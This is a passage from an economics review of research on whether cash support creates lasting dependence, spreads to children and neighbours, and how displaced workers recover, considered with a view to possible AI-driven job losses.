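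No otherwise typical group in these studies was promised enough to live on for life. Alaska's dividend has no end date, but even if it were paid monthly, it would not cover rent in many cities. The German payment might have covered basic needs, but it stopped after three years. A permanent payment would probably reduce work somewhat more than the trials suggest. The lottery results suggest the effect could be much larger, but nobody has measured it.

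### Jobs were available to almost everyone

Almost all of these people lived in economies where employers were hiring. Wages for low-paid American workers were rising quickly during the OpenResearch trial, and participants counted as working less when they took fewer of the available jobs. If AI had permanently reduced demand for labour across the economy, many of them would have had no offer to turn down. Cash would then have less effect on total employment, because a job that one person turned down could go to someone else who wanted it. Corinth and Mayhew also doubt that the results would apply to an economy transformed by AI.

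A Finnish trial came closer to the situation of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income to people on unemployment benefits, many of them long out of work. According to Bernhard and colleagues, researchers found no effect on employment compared with ordinary unemployment benefits. Both groups received money from the state, however, so the trial mainly tested the effect of removing conditions from benefits. The recipients may have lacked suitable job offers, but other people in Finland were still finding jobs.

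Seattle and Gary were the two trial sites where the local job market collapsed, and also the two where the comparison between families failed. Even sound data from either city would have covered a slump in one industry and one place, when workers could still look for jobs elsewhere. They could not do that if demand for human work fell everywhere.

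## Whether dependence outlasts the need, in individuals, families and communities

The evidence that dependence lasts after payments stop, or spreads to children and neighbours, is weaker than the evidence that cash reduces work while people receive it. The longest follow-up of an American experiment found lower earnings decades later, mostly near retirement age. The clearest evidence that parents pass benefit use on to their children comes from disability insurance, which differs from most of the cash a displaced worker would receive.

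### Why most stays are short but most recipients are long-term

In 1983 Bane and Ellwood studied unbroken periods, or spells, on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main American cash benefit for poor families. About half of the spells ended within two years, and roughly one in six lasted eight years or more. Yet about half of the people receiving AFDC at any one time were in one of these long spells.

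Both findings are true because long spells accumulate. Suppose nine people start a one-year spell each year and one person starts a ten-year spell. After ten years, the rolls contain nine people in short spells and ten in long spells, one begun in each of the past ten years.

| | People starting a spell in a year | People on the rolls |
|---|---|---|
| In one-year spells | 9 | 9 |
| In ten-year spells | 1 | 10 |
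| Share in ten-year spells | 10% | 53% |
| Average full length of their spells | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |

Suppose ten people who have lost their jobs claim a benefit each year, and all claimants receive the same amount. Nine of the ten leave after one year, and the other stays for ten years. Once this pattern is established, 19 people are on the rolls at any time, and more than half of the money goes to the ten long-term claimants. A two-year time limit would affect only one entrant in ten but would cut the rolls from 19 people to 11.

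A wave of layoffs could also make dependence seem to grow even if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose 100 people start a spell in one year, ten times the usual number, and 90 of the spells are short and 10 are long. That year, 19 of the 109 recipients are in long spells, or 17 percent. A year later, the 90 short spells have ended, and 19 of the 28 recipients are in long spells, or 68 percent. To see whether benefits are holding people back, a government would have to follow everyone who started in the same year, not just count current recipients.

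Some people also return to welfare after leaving, so looking only at single spells understates long-term use. In 1986, Ellwood added up repeated spells and estimated that about 30 percent of women who ever received AFDC would spend a total of eight or more years on it. Among those receiving it at any one time, the share was about 65 percent.

### Lower earnings decades after the payments

The negative income tax trial in Seattle and Denver paid families for three or five years in the 1970s. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) used government records to follow the adults and their children for about four decades. The payments raised benefits by an average of $2,700 a year per adult, in 2013 prices.

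The surviving files contained no names, so Price and Song identified families by family members' birthdays. For example, very few mothers have three sons born on the same three dates. Price and Song matched 45 percent of the parents and 59 percent of the children, all from families with at least two children.

| Outcome after the experiment | Adults, compared with the control group | Their children, compared with the control group |
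|---|---|---|
| Share working in a given year | 3.3 percentage points lower | No clear difference |
| Annual earnings | About 1,800 dollars lower | No clear difference |
| Ever applied for disability benefits | 6.3 points higher | No clear difference |
| Ever received disability benefits | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Price and Song's study came out in a journal in October 2026, and the estimates for adults in its final appendix are the same as in the 2017 draft. By these estimates, adults lost about $3 of lifetime earnings for each extra dollar of benefits, including $2.40 after the experiment ended. These figures discount future earnings by 3 percent for each year of delay. At 10 percent a year, the loss after the experiment falls to 87 cents.

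In the two years after the three-year payments stopped, recipients worked and earned about as much as the control group. The loss appeared later and was largest between the ages of 50 and 60, when many people leave work for good. This looks more like early retirement than a habit of idleness that began during the payments. A short follow-up can therefore miss a lasting effect. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were looking for work again as their payments ended, but the oldest of them will not turn 50 until about 2030.

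Price and Song considered several explanations. Recipients may have saved some of the money and retired earlier, but the lost earnings exceed the payments. They may have lost skills while out of work, but their hourly wages were no lower in the first two years afterwards.

A change of occupation is a more promising explanation. The 2017 draft found no sign that recipients had changed occupation more often than the control group, but Price and Song (2018) described the long-term effects as "possibly driven by occupational changes". According to their appendix, people who had received three years of payments ended up in more repetitive jobs that required less reasoning, mathematics and language. Such a job might pay as well as another at 35 but be harder to keep, or less worth keeping, at 55. If so, the payments caused dependence in the strict sense, even though recipients were as willing to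 work as anyone else.

The appendix gives little support to the idea that payments weakened the work ethic. Interviewers asked men six questions about work and women ten, and most answers barely differed from the control group's. The one clear difference suggested a stronger work ethic, since men in families that received payments agreed slightly more that a household head who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. But the men answered, on average, less than a year after enrolling, too early to detect a slow change in norms.

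The main doubt about these results is whether the groups were comparable at the start. Riddell and Riddell concluded that random assignment had failed in Seattle. Price and Song also found that Seattle adults due to receive payments had earned about 1,400 dollars less than the control group before the payments started. They adjusted for earlier earnings, which reduced the estimated loss from about 2,400 dollars a year to 1,800, but the adjustment may not remove the whole difference between the groups.

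In Denver, where they found no such imbalance, the estimated loss was also close to 1,800 dollars. That figure is less certain because the sample was smaller, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. Because the two cities' estimates are similar, faulty enrolment in Seattle is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even so, the evidence for a lasting loss of earnings is only suggestive.

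Five years of payments did not reduce adults' later earnings measurably more than three years did, but they led to more disability applications. The children's results fit the dependence view better. Children whose parents received payments for five years were 3.4 percentage points less likely to work in a given year than children from the three-year group, and 3.5 points more likely to have received disability benefits. Price and Song advise caution because they tested many subgroups, and some will differ by chance. It would also be surprising if two extra years of payments caused a difference that lasted through adulthood. Across all the children, the results rule out an average fall in earnings of more than about 7 percent.

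The control families could claim ordinary welfare, so the experiment measured the effect of more generous support. It does not show what would have happened to families with no support.

### A work subsidy whose effect faded

If years on benefits create a habit of not working, years in a job might create the opposite habit. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project came close to testing this in the 1990s by offering a subsidy to randomly chosen single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year. Parents could receive the subsidy for three years, but only if they started full-time work within 12 months (Card and Hyslop, 2005, *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers*).

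The subsidy paid half the gap between a parent's earnings and a target, which was 37,000 Canadian dollars a year in British Columbia. A parent who earned 15,000 dollars there received another 11,000. Work therefore paid much better than welfare while the subsidy lasted.

The effect peaked 15 months after random assignment and then faded. Card and Hyslop found no lasting effect on wages and little or none on welfare use. They attribute about half of the peak to the deadline, which gave parents a reason to find a job quickly. The gap narrowed partly because many parents in the control group left welfare without the subsidy.

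*Welfare Recipients Respond to Complex Incentives*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), separately examines how the subsidy encouraged parents who had already qualified for it to choose work over welfare. Between 60 and 90 percent of this effect remained immediately after the subsidy ended, but it then shrank by about 3 percent a month. At that rate, half of what remained would be gone in just under two years.

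These results count against a strong habit of either welfare or work. Many parents left welfare on their own after a year or more, and those drawn into work by the subsidy did not stay in work much longer than they would have without it. A supporter of the dependence view could reply that welfare was still available to anyone who gave up a job, so a new habit of work was unlikely to last. The jobs also seem to have taught few skills that employers would pay more for.

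SSP Plus, a smaller part of the project, had more lasting results. It combined the same subsidy with up to three years of intensive help with finding and keeping a job. Bobonis, Bonikowska and colleagues (2026), in *A Helping Hand Goes a Long Way*, followed participants through tax records for up to 20 years. The additional help raised annual earnings by 20 to 27 percent over the period, and participants were more likely to work full time during the first decade. They searched for work more, changed jobs more often and moved to firms that paid better.

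Only about 300 people were offered these services, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But all of them had long been on welfare, and many could still build better careers with the right help. This fits Ellwood's idea that long-term recipients may lose confidence, and suggests that the loss can be reversed when employers are hiring.

### Separating a parent's benefits from a parent's bad luck

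The American welfare reform law of 1996 stated that children born into families on welfare were three times as likely as others to be on welfare as adults. Such a pattern would arise even if welfare had no effect on children, because poverty, poor health and a lack of local jobs tend to persist across generations.

A parent's job loss can itself make children more likely to claim benefits as adults. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) compared Canadian children whose fathers lost their jobs when firms closed with children whose fathers had earned similar amounts but kept their jobs. As adults, the children of displaced fathers earned about 9 percent less and were more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. The losses were concentrated among children from the poorest families. If AI displaced many parents, more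 of their children would therefore probably claim benefits later, even if the parents' own benefits did no harm.

Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014), in *Family Welfare Cultures*, separated the effect of a benefit from these other influences by studying Norway's disability insurance. Rejected applicants can appeal, and the appeal system assigns their cases to judges effectively at random. Some judges approve many more appeals than others, so whether a borderline applicant receives the benefit depends partly on which judge hears the case.

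Suppose a strict judge approves 10 of 100 parents and a lenient judge approves 30 of 100 similar parents. Each parent has one adult child. Later, 3 percent of the children in the first group claim disability insurance, compared with 4.2 percent in the second. The effect of a parent's award on the child's chance of claiming is:

(4.2 − 3.0) / (30 − 10) = 0.06

Dahl and colleagues found that awarding disability benefits to a parent raised the child's chance of claiming them by 6 percentage points over the first five years and by 12 points after ten years. According to Price and Song, the increase was about 200 percent of the average rate, so an award roughly tripled a child's chance of claiming. The estimates apply to parents whose cases were close enough for the choice of judge to matter. They may not apply to parents with severe disabilities, whom any judge would approve.

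A parent's award did not make children more likely to claim other benefits. If it had made them less ashamed of living on public money in general, those claims should have risen too. Dahl and colleagues therefore thought children had probably learned about disability insurance from their parents' experience, including how to apply and their chances of success. This explanation also fits the lack of an average effect on children in Seattle and Denver, since knowing about a cancelled experiment would not help anyone claim a disability benefit.

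In 1993 the Netherlands tightened the rules for people already on disability insurance, but exempted those above an age limit of 45. Dahl and Gielen (2021), in *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance*, compared the children of parents just below and just above the limit. Children whose parents lost the benefit or had it reduced were 11 percent less likely to receive disability insurance as adults. They also earned about 2 percent more and stayed in education longer, and their use of other benefits did not change.

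Better knowledge of how to claim benefits cannot easily explain the extra schooling. Children may have studied more because they expected less from the state, as Lindbeck and Nyberg's theory of upbringing predicts, or because they saw their parents go back to work. The second explanation depends on parents finding jobs, and Dutch employment grew strongly in the late 1990s.

The Norwegian and Dutch findings concern only disability insurance and may not apply to other cash payments for displaced workers. Disability claimants have to prove that their ability to work is limited, so experience with the system helps them, and a successful claim keeps people out of jobs. With a UBI, parents would have no application skills to pass on, and a child who took a job would keep the payment. The findings are more relevant to displaced workers who move onto disability insurance, as many did after earlier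 losses of industrial jobs.

Studies of children who themselves received disability benefits are also of limited use here. *The Labor Market Consequences of Receiving Disability Benefits During Childhood* (Levere, 2019) studied the effects of a US Supreme Court decision that made it easier for children to qualify for Supplemental Security Income (SSI). Each additional year under the easier rules reduced a person's total earnings up to age 30 by 1,600 dollars and made them more likely to receive benefits as an adult.

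*Does Supplemental Security Income inhibit success?*, from the research organisation Equitable Growth, describes Manasi Deshpande's study of young people who lost SSI after a 1996 reform. On average, higher earnings replaced only about a third of the lost benefit. Support may have reduced their work somewhat, but most of them could not make up for its loss by working more.

### Cash welfare and the next generation

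The main evidence on ordinary cash welfare comes from the 1996 American reform. It replaced AFDC, which had no time limit, with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Federal money could support an adult for no more than five years in total, and some states set limits as short as two years. Most parents also had to work or prepare for work. AFDC had reached more than seven in ten poor children, but two decades after the reform, TANF reached just over two in ten.

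Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2022) found that a mother's use of AFDC raised her daughter's chance of using it by at least 25 percentage points, and that the reform halved this link. But daughters did not rely less on the wider safety net or earn more. The link weakened partly because the programme had become much harder to get, and many daughters seem to have used food or disability assistance instead.

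Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2025), in *Childhood Welfare Exposure and Economic Outcomes for Adult Daughters and Sons*, measured the share of childhood a person spent on welfare. The reform reduced this share very little for children with short stays and much more for those with long ones. Hartley and colleagues used the children with short stays to estimate how adult outcomes would have changed without the reform, and attributed the rest of the change among children with long stays to their shorter time on welfare.

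One additional percentage point of childhood on welfare had these effects on the share of early adulthood spent on cash, food or disability assistance:

| Position among adults, by time on assistance | Daughters | Sons |
|---|---|---|
| Low use (10th percentile) | +1 point | +1 point |
| Middle | No effect | +0.6 points |
| High use (90th percentile) | −0.6 points | −0.4 points |

More time on welfare in childhood led to more time on assistance among adults who used little of it, as the dependence view predicts, but to less among the heaviest users. Politicians usually mean these heavy users when they talk about families trapped on welfare, and the reform seems to have increased their time on assistance as adults by reducing their time on welfare as children.

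The results for earnings support the dependence view more clearly, but only for daughters. In the lower half of the earnings distribution, each additional percentage point of childhood spent on welfare reduced a daughter's earnings by 1 to 2 percent of the federal poverty line, mainly because she worked fewer hours. Ten points, or nearly two years, would reduce her earnings by 10 to 20 percent of the poverty line. Hartley and colleagues found no such loss for sons. Daughters were more likely to become single parents and qualify for cash welfare, so growing up with it may have affected their plans more.

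It is hard to attribute the whole effect to time on welfare. The reform also pushed many mothers into work during an economic boom, and the government had recently increased wage supplements for low-paid parents. Daughters may have benefited from their mothers' jobs and higher earnings. A time limit would help daughters less if their mothers could not find work.

Cash can also help children. Aizer, Eli and colleagues (2016), in *The Long Term Impact of Cash Transfers to Poor Families*, studied Mothers' Pensions, which American states and counties paid to poor mothers between 1911 and 1935. Recipients' sons lived a year longer than the sons of rejected applicants, stayed in school about a third of a year longer and earned more as adults. Price and Song put the income gain at 14 percent or more, and their own results for Seattle and Denver rule out a gain that large.

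Price and Song suggest two reasons for the difference. Mothers' Pensions went to families in greater need, with few other sources of help. They also discouraged work less than the experiment, which cut payments by 50 to 80 cents for each additional dollar a family earned. Money may therefore help children most when it prevents severe poverty and parents can keep it if they work. A displaced family with savings and a working partner would probably gain less than one about to lose its home.

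### Neighbours and whole towns

Unlike most trials, the Manitoba experiment offered a guaranteed income to a whole community at one of its sites. Every household in Dauphin, a farming town of about 10,000 people, could claim it for three years. Calnitsky and Latner (2017), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, estimated that the share of people in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points.

The same experiment also paid scattered families in the city of Winnipeg. Calnitsky and Latner compared the two sites and attributed nearly 30 percent of the fall in Dauphin, or a little over 3 percentage points, to the community. People may have felt less pressure to work when their neighbours could claim the same payment, or may have enjoyed time off more when their friends had it too.

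One way to interpret this figure is as a chain reaction. Suppose that whenever one person stops working, the example leads another 0.3 people to stop, who in turn influence others. The total effect is the direct effect multiplied by:

1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43

A direct fall of 7.9 points would then grow to 11.3 points in total and stop there. Work could collapse, as it can in the stigma model, only if each person who stopped working led at least one more to stop. The evidence from Dauphin gives some support to the idea that not working spreads among neighbours, but no sign that it spreads without limit.

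This evidence comes from a single town, which differed from Winnipeg in many ways besides the number of people who could claim. Residents also knew that the payments would last only three years. Some said they had stopped working to care for relatives, study or recover from illness, or because suitable jobs were scarce. The estimate covers only the years of the payments, so it doesn't show whether a new norm lasted after they ended.

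Studies have reached different conclusions about whether one person's disability insurance leads neighbours to claim it too. Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad found no sign that it did among close neighbours of Norwegians who won disability insurance on appeal. The neighbours may not have known about the award, and a single award would hardly change what people on a street consider normal.

Rege, Telle and Votruba (2012), in *Social Interaction Effects in Disability Pension Participation*, studied larger local changes that occurred when plants in Norway cut jobs. They estimated that when the share of older workers on disability pensions in a neighbourhood rose by one percentage point, the share of others who joined them over the next four years rose by about half a point. These job cuts are closer to what AI might do to a town with one large employer. But layoffs at a big plant also make it harder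 for everyone nearby to find work, so some of the effect may come from the shortage of jobs rather than the neighbours' example.

In *Are 'Cultures of Worklessness' Passed Down the Generations?*, Shildrick and colleagues (2012) searched at length in very poor neighbourhoods of Glasgow and Middlesbrough for families in which three generations had never worked. They found none, although British politicians have often described such families. They instead interviewed 20 families in which a parent had been out of work for many years and a grown-up child was also unemployed.

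The parents in the twenty families wanted their children to do better, and the younger generation wanted jobs. Shildrick and colleagues also cite survey evidence that fewer than 1 percent of workless households might contain two generations who had never worked. Twenty families cannot represent the whole country, and people may tell an interviewer what they think is respectable. Dependence could also pass to children who do work, but less than they otherwise would have. Still, the search shows that the families politicians describe are extremely rare, even in places where they should be easiest to find.

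Macmillan's *Intergenerational Worklessness in the UK and the Role of Local Labour Markets* (2014) examines the more common case of sons whose fathers were out of work. These sons spent more time without a job than other sons, but mainly where local unemployment was high. If they had simply inherited a dislike of work, the difference should also have been large where jobs were plentiful. Wilson's account of Chicago, which traces the habits of jobless families to the loss of local work, fits this pattern better.

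## Whether displaced workers find comparable work again

Most displaced workers find another job, but those who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff still earn less on average than they otherwise would have, ten or even twenty years later. Total employment has recovered from earlier waves of displacement, but in the best-studied cases this was mainly because people other than the displaced workers took the new jobs.

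### Earnings after a mass layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the classic study of these losses, used employers' quarterly wage reports to follow a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986. Among people who had spent at least six years at one firm, it compared those who left with those who stayed. Some workers quit or lose their jobs for poor performance, so the main results cover only firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, where few departures would be the worker's own doing.

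Six years after leaving their jobs, these workers earned 25 percent less than they would have if they had stayed, a loss of about $1,500 a quarter in 1987 prices. Their earnings barely recovered after the third year. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

Jacobson and colleagues included only people who earned some wages in every calendar year, so the loss came mostly from lower earnings while employed, not from long unemployment. Leaving out people who never worked again probably makes their estimate of the loss too low. Factory workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less.

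Pennsylvania was in a deep slump, and unemployment in Pittsburgh averaged 13.5 percent in 1982 and 1983. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that displaced workers' earnings losses would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state had had Philadelphia's stronger labour market. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found that losses in Connecticut were smaller, at more than 30 percent at first and up to 15 percent after six years. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who had claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had unusually many claimants. People who find a good job straight away have little reason to claim, so this doesn't show that the insurance caused the losses.

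### Losing a job in a recession

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covered men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who left when the firm cut at least 30 percent of its workforce.

| Compared with similar men who kept their jobs | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
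|---|---|---|
| Earnings loss in the first year | 25% | 39% |
| Earnings loss 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15 to 20% |
| Total loss over 20 years, in years of earlier pay | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Workers displaced when the unemployment rate was below 6 percent lost 1.4 years of pay, while those displaced when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. These totals discount future losses by 5 percent a year. In a recession, men in their twenties and men in their forties both lost about 22 percent of what they would otherwise have earned.

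Earnings recovered at about the same pace whether people lost their jobs in good or bad years, so those who lost them in a recession started with lower earnings and remained behind. If Goldman Sachs is right that companies tend to put off automating until recessions, many people would lose their jobs to AI when job loss reduces earnings the most.

Unemployment insurance covers little of this loss. For someone who earned 50,000 dollars a year, losing 1.4 years of pay means losing 70,000 dollars, while a benefit of half the old wage for 26 weeks would pay 12,500. Much of the loss comes after the person has found a worse-paid job and no longer qualifies for benefits. Davis and von Wachter point out that even Germany's longer-lasting benefits replace only a modest share of the loss.

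These estimates apply to people who lost stable jobs at shrinking firms. US employers made about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship.

### Who recovers

An average can also hide large differences among people who lost the same kind of job. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,500 people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. It compared each person with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of similar workers at surviving firms, with almost the same earnings history.

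Over five years, the average worker lost the equivalent of 1.26 years of their earlier earnings. The most common loss was only 0.28 years, or a little over three months, and about 3,600 people earned more than their twins. Only a minority had catastrophic losses, but Hanushek and colleagues seem too optimistic when they conclude that most workers recover quickly. When they divide the workers into ten equal groups by size of loss, average earnings in the six worst-hit groups never return to their earlier path.

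Governments would find it hard to predict who will need long-term support. Together, age, education, sex, occupation, place and even the firm that closed explain only 17 percent of the variation in workers' losses. Workers differed more clearly in what they did after losing their jobs. Those who recovered tended to change employer, occupation or region at once, while those who did badly moved less at first and then changed jobs repeatedly. Wage insurance avoids the need to predict who will need support, because its payments depend on what a person earns in the next job.

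The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again and 18.3 percent were unemployed, while the national unemployment rate was 4.3 percent. Of those who had lost a full-time job and were working in another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The re-employment rate rises and falls with the economy, and was 56 percent in January 2012.

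These surveys compare new pay with old pay. A worker whose pay returns to its old level after three years counts as recovered, even if former colleagues have had three years of raises.

### How much of the loss comes from technology

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers in each occupation raised their computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017. They found that earnings fell most for workers displaced from occupations where these requirements rose fastest.

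One explanation is that new jobs in the old occupation require skills that the displaced worker lacks. A bookkeeper who cannot use the software employers now ask for might take a lower-paid job as a cashier, where the skills she has are still useful.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, divide the loss differently. Losing an employer that pays all its workers more than other firms do explains only 17 percent of the fall in wages. More than half comes from losing a good match, a job that suited that worker unusually well. The 45 percent and the share due to lost matches can overlap. The bookkeeper may have been worth more to her old firm than to any other because it still used the old software. Training could teach her the new program, but she might need years to find another employer who suits her as well.

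Workers can lose earnings even when employment in their occupation grows. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) found that labour-saving technologies predict lower earnings for all exposed workers. Technologies that make labour more productive tend to increase employment in the occupation, but they still predict lower earnings for its older or highly paid workers, whose experience is with earlier methods.

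*What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studies Dutch firms that automated, whether or not they made mass layoffs. It uses a survey of firms' spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts and warehouse systems, to find years in which this spending, as a share of costs, was at least three times the firm's usual level. About 29 percent of the 35,567 firms in the paper's 2020 version had such a year between 2000 and 2016.

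Workers who had been at a firm for at least three years when it automated lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings over the next five years. They worked fewer days, but their daily wages did not clearly fall. Benefits made up only part of the loss, and some older workers retired early. Investment in computers did not cause similar losses.

The average Dutch loss of 9 percent of a year's pay is far smaller than the German loss of 1.26 years' pay, but the Dutch average includes everyone who kept their job. If one in ten workers left because of automation and those workers bore the whole loss, they would each have lost 90 percent of a year's pay on average. An earlier version of the Dutch study, *Automatic Reaction*, concludes that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. The Dutch workers therefore rarely competed with thousands of others who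 had lost the same kind of job at the same time, as workers might if many firms adopted AI together.

### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened to the women by comparing cities that made the change in different years.

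Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to trace telephone operators from one census to the next, because many women changed their surnames when they married. Ten years after their jobs were automated, former operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

The other group was young women who reached working age after the switchboards had gone. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts. Some took office jobs at a similar skill level, and others took less skilled service jobs, including kinds of work that had not existed before.

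The loss was therefore permanent for the occupation and for many operators, but temporary for young women as a group. A government would have concluded that nobody needed help for long if it had looked only at young women's employment, and might have concluded that women's work was disappearing if it had looked only at the former operators.

The experience of telephone operators offers only limited reassurance about AI, because the lost jobs made up only around 2 percent of employment among young, white, US-born women, the group that supplied most operators, and other employers were adding clerical jobs. AI can already do much of that clerical work and could affect many occupations at once.

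### Places that lost their factories to Chinese imports

Imports from China grew quickly after the United States granted it permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the pressure this put on towns that depended on industries such as textiles and furniture. Automation, like trade, can permanently take work away from a town.

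*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used government records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both the affected areas and their workers. After 2010, the number of jobs in these areas more than recovered, but nearly all of the gain came from young adults and foreign-born immigrants taking their first US jobs there. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. Most stayed in the labour market, but their earnings never fully recovered.

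The share of adults with a job also remained low. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 60,000 have jobs. The factories cut 6,000 jobs, and over the next 15 years other employers add 8,000 while the adult population grows by 10,000. The town has recovered if measured by the number of jobs, which is now 62,000, but not if measured by the share of adults working, which has fallen from 60 percent to about 56 percent.

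Fewer people moved in or out of the affected areas, and this was still true in 2019. In standard economic models, by contrast, people leave a town that has lost its jobs until the remaining workers can find work. Workers in exposed industries also suffered lasting losses in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to the 2026 version of *Places versus People*, so the American pattern is not simply a result of weak unemployment benefits.

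Government transfers replaced little of the wage income lost to Chinese import competition. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered a local area's annual household wage income by about $550 per working-age adult, while transfers rose by about $58 per person. Disability benefits made up more of that increase than unemployment benefits did, which suggests that some people treated the loss of work as permanent.

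### Coal prices and disability claims

A rise in disability claims after a town loses its jobs could mean that people have become less willing to work, or that the available work has become less worth having. To tell which, researchers need a change in local pay that local attitudes did not cause. Coal prices provide one. They rose sharply after the Arab oil embargo of the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, raising and then lowering incomes in mining counties. Black (2019) explains in *Using natural resource shocks to study economic behavior* that such price changes are unlikely to have local causes.

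In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) found that when local earnings fell by 10 percent, disability insurance payments rose by 3 to 4 percent. Supplemental Security Income payments, which go to poor people with disabilities, rose by 4 to 7 percent. Claims fell when earnings rose. Because these changes followed the price of coal, a decline in character is unlikely to explain the claims.

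Claims responded much more strongly to permanent changes in earnings than to temporary ones. The burden of applying can explain this difference, because applicants have to stop or sharply reduce work, gather medical evidence and wait for a decision that may go against them.

Suppose a miner with damaged lungs could still do light work. Disability insurance would pay him $2,000 a year more than he can earn during a slump, but applying would cost him $6,000 in lost pay and expenses. If he expects the slump to last two years, the extra income would total at most $4,000, so he keeps working. If he expects the mine never to reopen, the extra income would cover the cost of applying in three years, so he applies. His health and his attitude to work are the same in both cases.

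A wave of disability claims after AI layoffs might be an early sign that workers expected the loss of work to last, and would not show that benefits had changed their character.

### Whether benefits make a local loss permanent

The coal study also supports part of the opposing argument. If claims rise when pay falls, some claimants would have worked for higher pay, so ill health alone does not explain their claims. Autor and Duggan (2006) found that the American disability rolls grew even though people's health had probably improved, and that the ageing of the baby boomers contributed little. Disability insurance rose from 10 percent of Social Security spending in 1985 to 17 percent about twenty years later.

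Once the miner has paid 6,000 dollars to get the benefit, he has a reason to keep it. Suppose a warehouse opens eight years later and offers him a job. Taking it could end his benefit, and if the warehouse closed he would have to apply again. The cost of applying, which kept him from claiming during a short slump, now keeps him from giving up the benefit. If many of his neighbours are in the same position, employers may find too few workers and go elsewhere. An open-ended benefit will then have helped turn a long but temporary slump into a permanent loss for the town.

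In areas exposed to Chinese imports, the share of adults in work was still low years after the number of jobs had recovered, as this argument predicts. But most of the former factory workers stayed in the labour market, so disability benefits cannot explain most of their lost earnings. The Pennsylvania workers earned wages every year and still lost a quarter of their expected pay. Hanushek and colleagues also cite research by Antoine Bertheau and colleagues, who found smaller losses after displacement in countries with more generous welfare systems. Those countries differ in other ways, including how they train workers, but the comparison does not support the idea that generous benefits are the main cause of the losses.

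Open-ended benefits probably keep some people from returning to work, although economists disagree about how many. There is much stronger evidence that displaced workers suffer lasting losses even when they keep working.

### Recovery across the whole economy

None of these cases permanently reduced the total number of jobs in the economy. Young women found other work after the switchboards closed, and even the areas hit hardest by Chinese imports eventually had more jobs than before. This supports the forecast that employers will create new work as AI takes over old tasks.

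The evidence does not support the assumption that support can stop once displaced workers are back in work. Suppose 1.5 million Americans a year lose their jobs to AI, as Briggs's forecast implies, and each loses the equivalent of 1.4 years of a $50,000 salary. Each year's group would lose $105 billion, more than four times the $22.5 billion cost of paying them $2,500 a month for six months. The true loss would probably be lower, because many of these workers would not have held stable jobs at large firms. But even if the loss to the economy is temporary, displaced workers can still lose far more than a few months of payments would replace.

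Each of these cases also affected only one occupation, industry or group of towns while employers elsewhere were hiring. More cases like them would not show whether demand for labour could fall everywhere. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) note that systematic evidence on how technology affects demand for labour over the long run is still limited.

If AI replaced people in many industries at once, displaced workers would face something like the job market of a deep recession, in which Davis and von Wachter found the largest losses. Every recession in their data ended, so workers may lose even more if demand for labour never recovers.

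## How people fare on lasting support without a job

People who lose their jobs involuntarily usually fare badly, even in countries with generous benefits. Most retired people are satisfied with their lives, although they also have no job and live largely on transfers. If demand for human work fell permanently, how people on lasting support fared would depend largely on whether their situation came to resemble involuntary job loss or retirement.

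### Income, structure and standing

Losing a job can harm people by taking away their income and the structure that work gives to the day. It can also lower their social standing, because most people expect healthy adults of working age to have a job. A transfer directly replaces only the income.

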